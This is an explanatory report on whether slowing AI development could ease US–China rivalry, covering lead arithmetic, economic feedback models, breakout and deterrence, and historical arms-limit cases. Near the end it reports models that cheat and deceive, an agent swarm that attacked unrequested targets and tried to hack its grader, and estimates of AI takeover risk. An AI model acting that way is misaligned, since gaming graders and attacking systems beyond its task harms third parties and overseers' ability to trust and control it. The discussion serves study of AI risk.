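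In November, the American government and AI companies moved to block all three routes at once. Parekh expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to about nine, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. These figures imply that the three routes together had shortened the lead by three to six months. Both forecasts were made within weeks of the new rules, and companies may find ways around the rules.

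The new rules also make it more likely that a later joint slowdown would preserve the American lead, because the less China can copy, the more it depends on its own research. Better security at American laboratories would have the same effect. Both measures make it easier for American politicians to accept a slowdown and give China less reason to want one.

*America First* also points out that a company can release new abilities more slowly without slowing its internal work nearly as much. If A did this, B would have less to copy while A's unreleased models kept improving. The gap between their released models would look stable even as A's lead in internal models, which is the lead that matters for war, grew.

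The lead in models is also only part of the American advantage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a country with less computing power can still build competitive models, because even American companies used only a fraction of their computing power for training. But such a country has much less left to run those models across its economy or to try out different approaches. A slowdown might shorten the nine-month lead and still leave the United States able to run many times as many copies of its models as China.

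### When a lead feeds on itself

Rivals usually catch up with a new technology in time, and the question is whether AI would be different. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models two blocs and follows three gaps between them: in the quality of their AI (x), in how widely they use it (z), and in the hardware they have to run it on (h). Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means that the blocs are equal. Once any temporary head start is over, the gaps change at these rates:

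dx/dt = λₓx + β min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z − τ max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μy + λₕh

Here y is the gap in income per person. A negative λ means a gap tends to close, for example because the follower imitates the leader. The terms β, ρ and μ can widen the gaps. Using AI teaches the leader how to improve it (β), better AI gets more use (ρ), and the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware (μ). The term τ slows the leader if it wants to use more AI than its hardware can run.

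When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, all the gaps close if λₓ + λ_z is negative and λₓλ_z is larger than βρ. This means imitation and market saturation must outweigh the feedback loop in which use improves AI and better AI gets more use. If the loop is stronger, any lead grows, however small. Sytsma calls this a decisive economic advantage, meaning a lead that keeps growing until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time.

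In Sytsma's model, fairly small differences in β and ρ can determine whether a lead shrinks or grows, as an example with made-up values shows. A λₓ of −0.14 on its own halves the quality gap in about five years. If λ_z is also −0.14 and β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps close slowly, and a fourfold lead shrinks to twofold in about 17 years. If β and ρ are both 0.2 instead, a twofold lead grows to fourfold in about 12 years and to sixteenfold in about 23.

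If a slowdown halves β and ρ, from 0.2 to 0.1, while the follower keeps copying as fast as before, the lead starts to shrink instead of growing. If the slowdown also halves the speed of copying, the lead still grows but takes twice as long to reach any given size. As in the lead arithmetic, a slowdown narrows the gap only if it slows the leader's progress more than it slows catching up.

AI that speeds up its own development corresponds to a positive λₓ, which means the quality gap widens even if nobody uses the AI for anything else. Slowing self-improvement could in principle make the gap shrink instead. If self-improvement adds 0.5 to λₓ and copying subtracts 0.14, a sixfold cut in self-improvement makes λₓ slightly negative. But Sytsma's equations hold these rates constant, whereas in a runaway the contribution from self-improvement would keep rising until copying could no longer offset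 it.

A shortage of hardware doesn't necessarily help the follower either. When hardware limits how much AI both blocs can use, the lead grows if

βμ > λₓ(λₕ + μ).

The leader earns more, buys more hardware, uses more AI and learns more from using it. A cap like Larsen and Dean's weakens the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, but not the one in which income buys hardware and hardware brings in more income. It may even strengthen that second loop, because companies move chips from research to serving paying customers.

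Sytsma ran thousands of simulations over wide ranges of these values, because nobody knows the true ones. In one group of results early leads faded, and in the other even modest leads became extreme. Slow investment delayed the growth of a lead but didn't prevent it. The follower gained much more by acting while the gap was small, and acting after an intelligence explosion had begun usually achieved little. Sytsma means economic measures, but a government in B's position could conclude that a preventive attack would also work better early.

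The simulations show what could happen under the model's assumptions, but give little evidence of how likely it is. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that companies can rely on it to do what they want. The model also leaves out the possibility that followers try harder as they fall further behind. Sytsma notes that if they did, a lead that grows forever in the model would settle at a very large but finite size.

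### Whether the leader can afford to slow alone

Parrack argues that the United States could slow down without waiting for China, because its most important advantage is its years-long lead in computing power rather than its companies' lead of a few months in research. The research lead could disappear overnight if China stole a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model works. Slowing down would give American companies time to improve their security.

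Parrack's earlier comparison is between a leading American company and a Chinese counterpart, where the American company has 3.5 times as much computing power and does research 1.9 times as fast. The American company could give up its surplus computing power and still keep pace. Alternatively, the United States could devote twice as much computing power to research as China does, extend its lead and use the rest for safety and security. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces.

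The figure of 17 assumes that the country does the research only once. If four competing American companies each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would be about 14, still very large. But the argument holds only if companies don't cut too far. A company with 3.5 times as many chips as its rival can cut its research computing by a factor of 3.5 before it has less than the rival. Larsen and Dean's cap, a cut of about 4.3, would leave the American company with a little less research computing than a Chinese company that didn't cut at all. Under the stricter split from Lifland and colleagues, the American company would have about a quarter as much as the Chinese one.

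The American company would start with better models to help with its research, which might make up for a small shortfall in chips. But the fourfold slowdown Krainin's condition requires would take nearly a sixfold cut in chips. Parrack's case supports moderate slowing by one country, and a fourfold slowdown would require China to slow too.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China pools its computing power and the United States can't. This is a real weakness, because the nine-to-one ratio compares whole countries, while research takes place in companies. If four equal Chinese companies merged their research, they would have slightly more computing power than the leading American company and, by Parrack's conversion, would do research about 7 percent faster. If both countries pooled all their computing power, American research would be about three times as fast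 as China's, but the American government would have to persuade fierce competitors to work together.

Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States slows down. The controls have already leaked badly, and restricted chips have reached China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, describes American policy as split between making technology deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and expects something in between. Anthropic sketched two versions of 2028, one in which the United States tightens controls and keeps its advantage, and another in which it doesn't and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic wants tighter controls and wrote the scenarios to argue for them.

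A slowdown also gives China time to erode the American advantage in chips. Suppose China needs five years to build enough chips to match today's American stock, and AI is two years from some dangerous level. Without a slowdown, the United States gets there first with most of its advantage intact. With a sixfold slowdown, AI takes twelve years, and China has time to catch up unless American production also keeps growing. American officials would see this as a drawback, but in the bargaining models it is one of the main ways that slowing could prevent a war, because it limits how strong A becomes.

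Parrack's remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. To spend twice as much on research as China, the United States has to know what China spends, and a government can only roughly estimate what a rival spends on secret projects. If American officials aimed to stay just ahead, they could discover too late that they had fallen behind. They would probably want a margin for error, and the larger the margin, the less they could slow down.

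A large lead can allow a country to slow down without falling behind, but it does little to reassure its rival. According to Parrack, the United States could slow its research and still run nine times as much AI as China, or even extend its lead. Readers in Beijing can see this as well as readers in Washington. Unilateral slowing of this kind may make AI safer and give both sides more time, but the rival can still expect the leader to become much stronger.

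AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) concludes that an American slowdown must come with a serious effort to get China to hold back too. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls for a détente built on AI arms control, but in June saw little sign of an agreement. China would gain most from an agreement that let it catch up before slowing down, while the United States would gain most from one that slowed both countries at once and stopped copying. A compromise could let China close part of the gap in return for inspections, but each government would be giving up what it values most.

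### How breakout could restore the gap

A smaller gap lasts only as long as both sides keep to the agreement. Suppose a joint slowdown has reduced A's lead to 1.3 times. If A secretly returns to its old speed while B continues to hold back, A needs about nine months to restore its lead of 5.7 times. Unused chips make this much faster. If A's chip stock has quadrupled under the cap, A could progress at about three times its old speed and restore the lead in less than three months.

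The table shows how large the gap becomes before B reacts, with A moving at three times its old speed and B still slowed sixfold.

| B reacts after | Lead if it began at 1.3 times | Lead if it began at 5.7 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.3 times | 10 times |
| 3 months | 7 times | 29 times |
| 6 months | 35 times | 150 times |

B's reaction can at best stop the gap from growing, and only if B can then move as fast as A. With far fewer chips, it probably can't. The more computing power the United States holds in reserve, as it would under Parrack's plan, the more B has to fear from a breakout.

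Narrowing the gap makes B feel safer, but it also endangers A by leaving it less time to respond if B cheats. If B were only a factor of 1.3 behind and returned to the old speed of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would overtake a slowed A in less than two months. From a factor of 5.7 behind, it would take 11 months.

These numbers are about AI capability, but a breakout succeeds only if the cheating state can turn that capability into an advantage its rival can't undo. A reader of Forethought's newsletter, commenting on a proposed agreement like this, noted that it is unclear how fast a defecting state could gain a decisive advantage, and asked whether governments should slow chip production too. That would limit how many chips either side could quickly return to research, but it would also reduce the customer income that makes a cap affordable.

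### Whether gradual progress can be decisive

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a June 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slight lead in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. Bauschard fairly complains that people assert this connection more often than they demonstrate it. No state has had superintelligence, so both sides have to argue from models and analogies.

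In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) say that AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it produced an extremely rapid leap in military power and undermined nuclear retaliation. If progress is gradual, they argue, other states will develop their own systems and stay roughly level, or will see what is coming and interfere. If they are right, slowing AI could prevent a decisive advantage altogether.

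The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed with the first condition in 2019. As Sytsma summarises the argument, a decisive advantage could emerge even if technology improves gradually and continuously. As the lead arithmetic shows, this could happen if progress is smooth but so fast that a rival a few months behind has far less advanced weapons.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives a hypothetical example in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one first goes to sea, the science of finding them would be fifty years beyond what planners expected by the time that submarine retired.

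At that speed, a nine-month lead is worth seven and a half years of ordinary progress. If everyone slowed sixfold and the follower stayed nine months behind, the lead would be worth 15 months. Few people would expect a navy to be helpless against another that is 15 months ahead. Kokotajlo's disagreement with Katzke and Futerman therefore depends less on whether progress is smooth than on how much progress happens during the follower's delay. Slowing helps in this case, as long as the delay doesn't grow too.

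Sytsma's model describes another gradual route, in which a growing economic lead eventually becomes decisive. Sytsma also cites a 2025 argument by Davidson that faster growth could make one state's economy so large that the state has control in practice. But a much larger economy doesn't guarantee control. Sytsma uses a hundredfold income gap to mark the severe cases, and the American economy is already far more than a hundred times the size of North Korea's, yet North Korea still deters an invasion, partly with nuclear weapons.

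### Deployment, countermeasures and nuclear weapons

People often hope that slow deployment will protect the follower. Several of the national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed saw adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The claim that adoption is decisive is among the better-supported ones in the debate, because it comes from people who have tried to change military organisations themselves.

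But slow deployment may only postpone the period when A has the advantage. Suppose A's AI designs a new way to find submarines, and the navy needs 24 months to install it. B's AI reaches the same level nine months later and designs a countermeasure. If that also takes 24 months to install, B is exposed from month 24 to month 33, which is as long as if both sides could install their systems immediately. If the countermeasure takes only 12 months, B has it ready by month 21 and is never exposed. B's protection depends on deploying a defence faster than A can deploy the weapon, or on seeing the weapon coming early enough to start sooner.

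*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that some analysts worry AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon, whose bargaining models appear above, doubts that AI could do this. He argues that such attempts could be defeated by countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

The odds favour a defender whose forces are large and varied. Suppose B has ten submarines and A can destroy each with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. A has only a 35 percent chance of destroying all ten. If the probability for each submarine is 99 percent, that chance rises to 90 percent. But if B also has a hundred equally vulnerable mobile launchers, A has only a one-in-three chance of destroying everything, and would need a probability of 99.9 percent for each target to raise that chance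 back to 90 percent. These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence, because one breakthrough in sensing could expose every submarine at once, and a single decoy method could protect them all.

A would also have to trust these probabilities enough to risk its cities on a system it could never fully test. That is a strong reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would be enough for a deliberate first strike. As long as retaliation remains likely, war would destroy so much that even a fast power shift leaves room for a deal.

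Nuclear weapons protect B less well against smaller demands. Ferguson recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that threatening all-out nuclear war carries such a high risk of catastrophe that opponents may not believe the threat. B could plausibly threaten retaliation if A tried to conquer it, but a threat to destroy both countries over a stretch of sea, a trade rule or a cyberattack would be much less plausible. A stronger A could win a long series of such disputes without B ever firing its missiles, much as the states in Fearon's model do with territory.

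Fear of losing its deterrent can lead a state to start a war even if the deterrent would have survived. Katzke and Futerman argue that B, the trailing state, might attack data centres or chip factories by conventional or cyber means, hoping to keep the war limited. They see three situations in which a race wouldn't carry this risk: B doesn't understand what is at stake, A, the leading state, keeps its project secret, or B believes it can still win. A slowdown that narrowed the gap would make B more likely to believe it can still win. But Aschenbrenner sees a danger in a close race, because rivals who are nearly level have the least time to spare for safety.

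B may also be unable to tell whether its deterrent is still secure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a state could enter a crisis unaware that a rival's secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems. None of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident of predicting how AI would change security, and the paper lists as an open question when AI will speed up militarily important science.

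A government that can't be sure its missiles would survive an attack can plan to launch them earlier in a crisis, or let a machine decide whether to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating retaliation, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. These measures would preserve B's deterrent against a deliberate attack by A, but they would also raise the risk that a false alarm starts a nuclear war.

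## Historical cases of limits placed on a coming power shift

Governments have previously debated or agreed to limits on weapons that could change the balance of power. In 1922, the main naval powers agreed to stop building battleships. In 1952, American officials considered postponing the first hydrogen bomb test, and from 1967 they debated banning missiles with several warheads. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment.

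| Case | What the limit covered | Technical threshold ahead | What rivals negotiated in the time gained | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, 1922–36 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | None that negotiators could see | Limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines in 1930 | Rearmament, then war in 1941 |
| Hydrogen bomb test, 1952 | Nothing, because Washington rejected the delay | Proof that the bomb worked | Nothing | A full Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1955 |
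| Multiple warheads, 1967–74 | Missile launchers from 1972, but not warheads | The end of flight testing | Limits on missile defences in 1972 | Soviet deployment from 1974 |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Centrifuges and enriched uranium | Enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb | No successor agreement | American withdrawal in 2018, air strikes in 2025 |

### Battleships and the 1922 treaty

After the First World War, the United States was on course to outbuild Japan's navy. Its 1916 programme included ten battleships and six battlecruisers. Japan's navy already took nearly a third of the government's budget and couldn't keep up for long. In November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), half of them still under construction. The 30 ships totalled about 846,000 tons.

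The Five-Power Treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the parties agreed not to start building capital ships for ten years. The United States also promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, which made it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan. The treaty resembles the deal in Chadefaux's model, in which a rising state limits its own future strength.

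Cheating on the naval treaty could not have brought a quick victory, because a battleship took about four years to build and foreign observers could see it in the shipyard. The treaty also required two years' notice of withdrawal.

The powers used the time to negotiate further. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies began competing in cruisers. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to solve this, but the London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines and extended the break in battleship building to 1936. Of the four cases, this is the best example of slower competition leaving room for repeated bargaining.

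The negotiators were worse at predicting which ships would matter. They limited aircraft carriers too, but let the United States and Japan turn some unfinished capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. Two of these, Japan's Akagi and Kaga, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which expired two years later. In 1937, Japan began building Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, well above the treaty's former limit of 35,000. After Germany defeated France in 1940, Congress approved a 70 percent expansion of the American navy. Japanese planners expected their own fleet to fall from about 70 percent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944. This expected decline gave them a reason to fight early, as in the theory of preventive attack. The American oil embargo of 1941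 gave them another, because Japan's fuel stocks were running down.

The Washington Naval Treaty lasted largely because it suited its signatories. Congress didn't want to pay for the 1916 fleet, Britain was in debt, and Japan's chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, thought his country couldn't afford a war with the United States, the only country likely to lend it the money. Japan left once its leaders no longer agreed with Kato. But the treaty itself also helped, because each government wanted to save money only if its rivals did too, and the treaty let each of them see that the others were scrapping ships.

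### The hydrogen bomb test of 1952

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, and a hydrogen bomb uses that explosion to fuse light ones, which releases far more energy. In January 1950, President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb to go ahead. Scientists found a promising design in 1951, but only a full-scale test could prove that it worked.

In April 1952, the State Department appointed a panel on disarmament, chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. On 6 May, one member, the engineer Vannevar Bush, suggested, only as an illustration, that the United States could promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same (State Department, *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament*, 1952). The United States could then check Soviet compliance without inspecting Soviet territory, because each country could detect a large test from a distance.

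At the same meeting, another member asked about a general "standstill" in armaments. Paul Nitze, the department's head of policy planning, replied that the two sides could hardly agree on what it would cover, since they would have to compare replacements, training and much else. A test ban avoided this problem by forbidding a single event that outsiders could detect. But another official, John Ferguson, worried that the ban would undermine the American argument that inspection must come first in any disarmament agreement.

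By September, the panel had formally recommended that the United States postpone the test. It argued that a success would show Soviet scientists that the bomb was possible and make them work harder. It added that America and its allies had more large cities to lose, and that their lead in atomic bombs made it safe to wait. Nitze objected that the Soviets could catch up under a ban and then break it. The secretaries of state and defence dismissed the proposal in October, and it never reached Truman.

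The test on 1 November released the energy of 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 40 times as much as the largest earlier test. It did not immediately give the United States a usable weapon. A government paper in ICAAD's archive of Marshall Islands nuclear documents describes a device of about 80 tons and estimates that weapons could enter the stockpile only about 18 months after a successful test. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the American test.

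The main argument against the panel is that Moscow would have developed the bomb anyway. An essay in The New York Review of Books finds no evidence that Soviet leaders hesitated to do so. According to the historians Galison and Bernstein, Secretary of State Dean Acheson had asked in 1949 how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm "by example". In June 1952, an expert on the Soviet Union also told the panel that there was no reason to delay, because Moscow would develop such weapons in any case, according to minutes that the panel's secretary sent to the CIA (Bundy, 1952, *LETTER TO MR. ALLEN W. DULLES FROM MCGEORGE BUNDY*).

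This is strong evidence against a unilateral halt, but weaker evidence against the panel's idea of a mutual test ban. Under a ban, the Soviets could have continued their research, but they could not have been sure their design worked without a test, which would have revealed the violation. Nobody asked them, so it is unknown whether they would have agreed. They might also have built a bomb without testing it, or tested one just after the Americans had lost time.

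The panel also worried that fallout from the test would carry clues to the American design. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists considers this worry well founded, because British scientists learned the key to the hydrogen bomb from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. Soviet scientists probably couldn't have learned much from the 1952 American test, though, because their equipment was too poor.

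The expert who spoke to the panel did not think new American weapons would frighten Moscow into a preventive war, since Soviet leaders would not "commit suicide for fear of death". As the expert expected, a very large jump in explosive power did not lead to a preventive attack. It also did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, because the Soviet Union already had atomic bombs and the Americans needed time to turn the new device into an arsenal.

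### Missiles with several warheads

In the 1960s, American engineers developed multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. MIRVs made striking first more attractive. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses up at least one missile for every enemy missile it destroys. With three accurate warheads on each, 100 missiles could destroy up to 300 in their silos. Both sides would then have a reason to launch early in a crisis.

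*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) uses government records to reconstruct the American debate over banning missiles with several warheads. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests of these missiles, but once a country had deployed them, outsiders could not tell them from missiles with a single warhead. A ban without inspectors on the ground therefore had to begin before either side had tested enough to trust its missiles.

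That left little time for a ban on testing the new weapons. State Department experts proposed one in January 1967, and the first American flight test took place in August 1968. By June 1969, the United States had tested its land-based version seven times and planned 21 more tests over the next year. Senator Edward Brooke had called for a moratorium that April, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told President Nixon that a moratorium would limit his options. Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency, proposed freezing the whole arms competition, a plan he called "Stop-Where-We-Are", but Nixon forbade him to present it to the Soviets.

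Smith's agency warned that the American lead would not last. It predicted that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles by 1978. Four hundred such missiles would carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American land-based missile. Even some of Kissinger's staff came to like the idea of a freeze.

In April 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged proposals to limit missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). The Americans offered to ban testing and deployment but not production, and demanded inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, without inspections. The American offer would have preserved a US advantage, because the United States had nearly finished its tests and the Soviets could no longer have gained the same knowledge. The Soviet offer would have let the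 Soviets keep testing until they caught up. Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger designed their offer to satisfy Congress and to fail in the talks.

The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze the number of launchers for five years. The Soviets could keep 1,618 land-based missiles, and the Americans 1,054. According to an official Defense Department history, the agreement limited neither multiple warheads nor total warheads. By an American estimate that year, the 1,710 launchers allowed to the United States accounted for about 5,900 warheads. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

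The negotiations produced a treaty limiting missile defences to two sites on each side. Records published by the National Security Archive show that Kissinger told Congress this would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive missiles. The argument made sense, because the military had partly justified putting multiple warheads on missiles as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences. But the United States kept deploying multiple warheads after the treaty had removed much of that justification.

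The Soviets began flight-testing their own missiles with several warheads in 1973, five years after the Americans. Kissinger, now worried about a "first strike world", proposed a freeze on Soviet tests of the land-based type that May, but Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, refused. The Soviets began deploying the missiles in 1974, adding about 500 warheads a year. In November 1974 the two sides agreed to limit each other to 1,320 launchers for missiles with several warheads, far too late to prevent such missiles.

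Kissinger gives a different account in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He says the administration went ahead because it had no other funded programme to balance the growing Soviet missile force, doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American ones, and had seen Moscow ignore hints about a ban. American briefing notes from 1972, *Special SALT BriefNotes*, also state that the Soviets had in effect rejected limits on these missiles.

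The Soviet record gives this account some support. Moscow turned down an American freeze proposal in 1964, when it was behind, and didn't negotiate seriously until it was near parity. It might have rejected any ban that left it without the new technology. But Kieninger's records show that Nixon barred the American delegation from raising the subject in the first talks, so the hints can't have been a serious test of Soviet interest. Most likely, neither side wanted to stop when a ban would have been easiest to check, the Americans because they were ahead and the Soviets because they were behind.

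### The Iran deal

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the type that sustains a nuclear explosion. Centrifuges raise that share to about 4 percent for ordinary reactor fuel and about 90 percent for weapons. Most of the work comes early, and standard enrichment formulas show that uranium at 3.67 percent has already received roughly 70 percent of the work needed for weapons grade, and uranium at 60 percent about 99 percent. A country with a large stock of partly enriched uranium can therefore enrich it to weapons grade very quickly.

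Iran's July 2015 agreement with six world powers aimed to lengthen that last stretch. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. American officials calculated that Iran would then need at least a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for one bomb. They wanted that year so that inspectors could detect such an attempt and governments could respond.

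Critics objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years, when Iran could legally build a large enrichment industry. President Obama conceded in an interview that Iran's breakout time might shrink almost to zero by years 13 to 15. Such a sudden change resembles the delayed jump in Krainin's model, and it could have given Iran's rivals a reason to attack before the limits ended.

The United States withdrew from the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, less than three years after it was reached, so it is unknown whether the limits would have left room for further bargaining or only postponed a shift in power. Inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the limits, and it continued to do so for about another year. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and first enriched uranium to 60 percent in 2021, and no successor agreement followed.

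The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium by 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). In The Jerusalem Post's *Iran has several tons of nuclear material outside IAEA's scope*, the head of Israel's atomic energy commission calls this the equivalent of more than ten nuclear devices. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined later in the twelve-day campaign.

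The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well, but they also ended most of the inspections. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 and has never let the IAEA visit. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). The agency also can't establish the current size or location of the uranium stock.

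Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access so far. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed an initial memorandum aimed at ending their war, but verification was still a sticking point (UN News, *US-Iran deal*, 2026). A few days later, the American government said that Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back (AFP, *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US*, 2026). But on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and again demanded access to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr plant, and Iran cited security concerns (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026).

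The Iran nuclear deal may deserve less credit than its supporters give it. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a weapon in 2003. If so, Iran may have kept the limits because it wanted sanctions lifted and had no immediate plan to build a bomb. But the limits did reduce what Iran could do, and its rivals had to respond to that as well as to its intentions. Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium grew only after the limits had broken down.

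Critics of the Iran nuclear deal were right that it bought time without settling the dispute. They can't show that it would have led to an Iranian bomb, because the United States withdrew before most of that time had passed. The case is better evidence that a delay can fail for lack of political support than that a technical threshold makes delay useless.

### What the cases suggest about AI

Naval and missile competition both shifted to whatever the agreements did not limit. Navies built more cruisers when they could not build battleships, and the United States put more warheads on each missile when it could not add launchers. A limit on chips would probably have a similar effect by making better algorithms more valuable. The naval powers could extend their limits to cruisers in 1930 because cruisers were also easy to count, but governments would find it much harder to extend a chip limit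 to algorithms.

The two nuclear weapons cases suggest setting limits before a threshold that others can observe. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight test or fallout. A company can train a model, test it and use it for research without any outward sign of what it can do. A waiting rule on new models could work like a test ban only if inspectors had access to the companies' records.

The time available to react to a violation differs even more. A navy that broke the 1922 treaty would have needed years to finish a battleship, and Iran under its nuclear deal would have needed about a year to make material for one bomb. An AI company under a cap could return chips to research within days, though building better models and usable weapons with them would take longer. The success of the naval treaty is therefore weak evidence of how well a cap on AI research would hold.

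American leaders twice rejected a limit partly because they expected to benefit from their lead, and both times the Soviet Union caught up within about five years. A government that leads in AI might take this as a warning not to overestimate the value of its lead. But hydrogen bombs and missiles did not help design their successors. If AI does, an early lead might grow instead of shrinking, and none of the four cases can rule that out.

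These four cases also can't show how often limits succeed. They are too few, and all are well known partly because of the conflicts that surrounded them. In two of them, governments rejected the proposed limits, so nobody knows what would have happened under them. A selection that included the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Anthropic treats as a loose model for AI, might look more hopeful.

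## What added time has done for alignment and defences

Supporters of slowing AI want time for technical work as well as diplomacy. The technical work consists of *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, and defence against misuse, such as repairing software before attackers can break into it. Both matter to A and B, because a deal between them is worth little if A loses control of its own AI, and A's lead helps it less in a war if B's networks are hard to attack.

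In 2026, AI companies withheld models or moved staff to safety work several times, and the results give some idea of what a few extra weeks or months can achieve.

### How many years alignment might need

Amodei compares slowing AI in 2023 for the sake of alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models sometimes cheat, deceive and attack other computers, so researchers can study how this behaviour arises and test remedies. Amodei therefore thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

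Amodei also thinks time is short. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Lifland writes that the AI Futures Project considers a year or two far too short to learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI helps with the research. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, it would favour resuming development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

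The two sides partly use different standards. A fall in risk from 45 to 15 percent would be a great reduction, but 15 percent is still not very small. Lifland's "many years" refers to making the risk very small, so both claims could be true. But Amodei also says in the second essay that the right choices can make the risks very small, and on that point he and Lifland disagree.

They also seem to disagree about what kind of problem alignment is. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Amodei as believing that operational excellence and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If misalignment comes mainly from faults such as badly designed training tasks, engineers can find and repair them in months, but nobody can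 say how long it will take if controlling a system much smarter than its overseers requires a scientific discovery.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, gave some support to the pessimists in September. When a researcher resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger replied that the researcher was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Without a plan, it is hard to be confident that a year or two will be enough, though this doesn't show that the work will take ten years.

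### Estimates of risk by lead time

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gave numerical estimates on this question in an October 2025 post, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. The estimates are personal judgements and don't come from data or a formal model.

| Situation | Time available for safety | Chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Strong international agreement | About 10 years | 7% |
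| US government makes gaining time a top priority | 1 to 3 years | 13% |
| Leading company spends much of its lead on safety | Part of a 2 to 9 month lead | 20% |
| Only a small group inside the company takes the risk seriously | Little or none | 45% |
| Almost nobody there takes it seriously | None | 75% |

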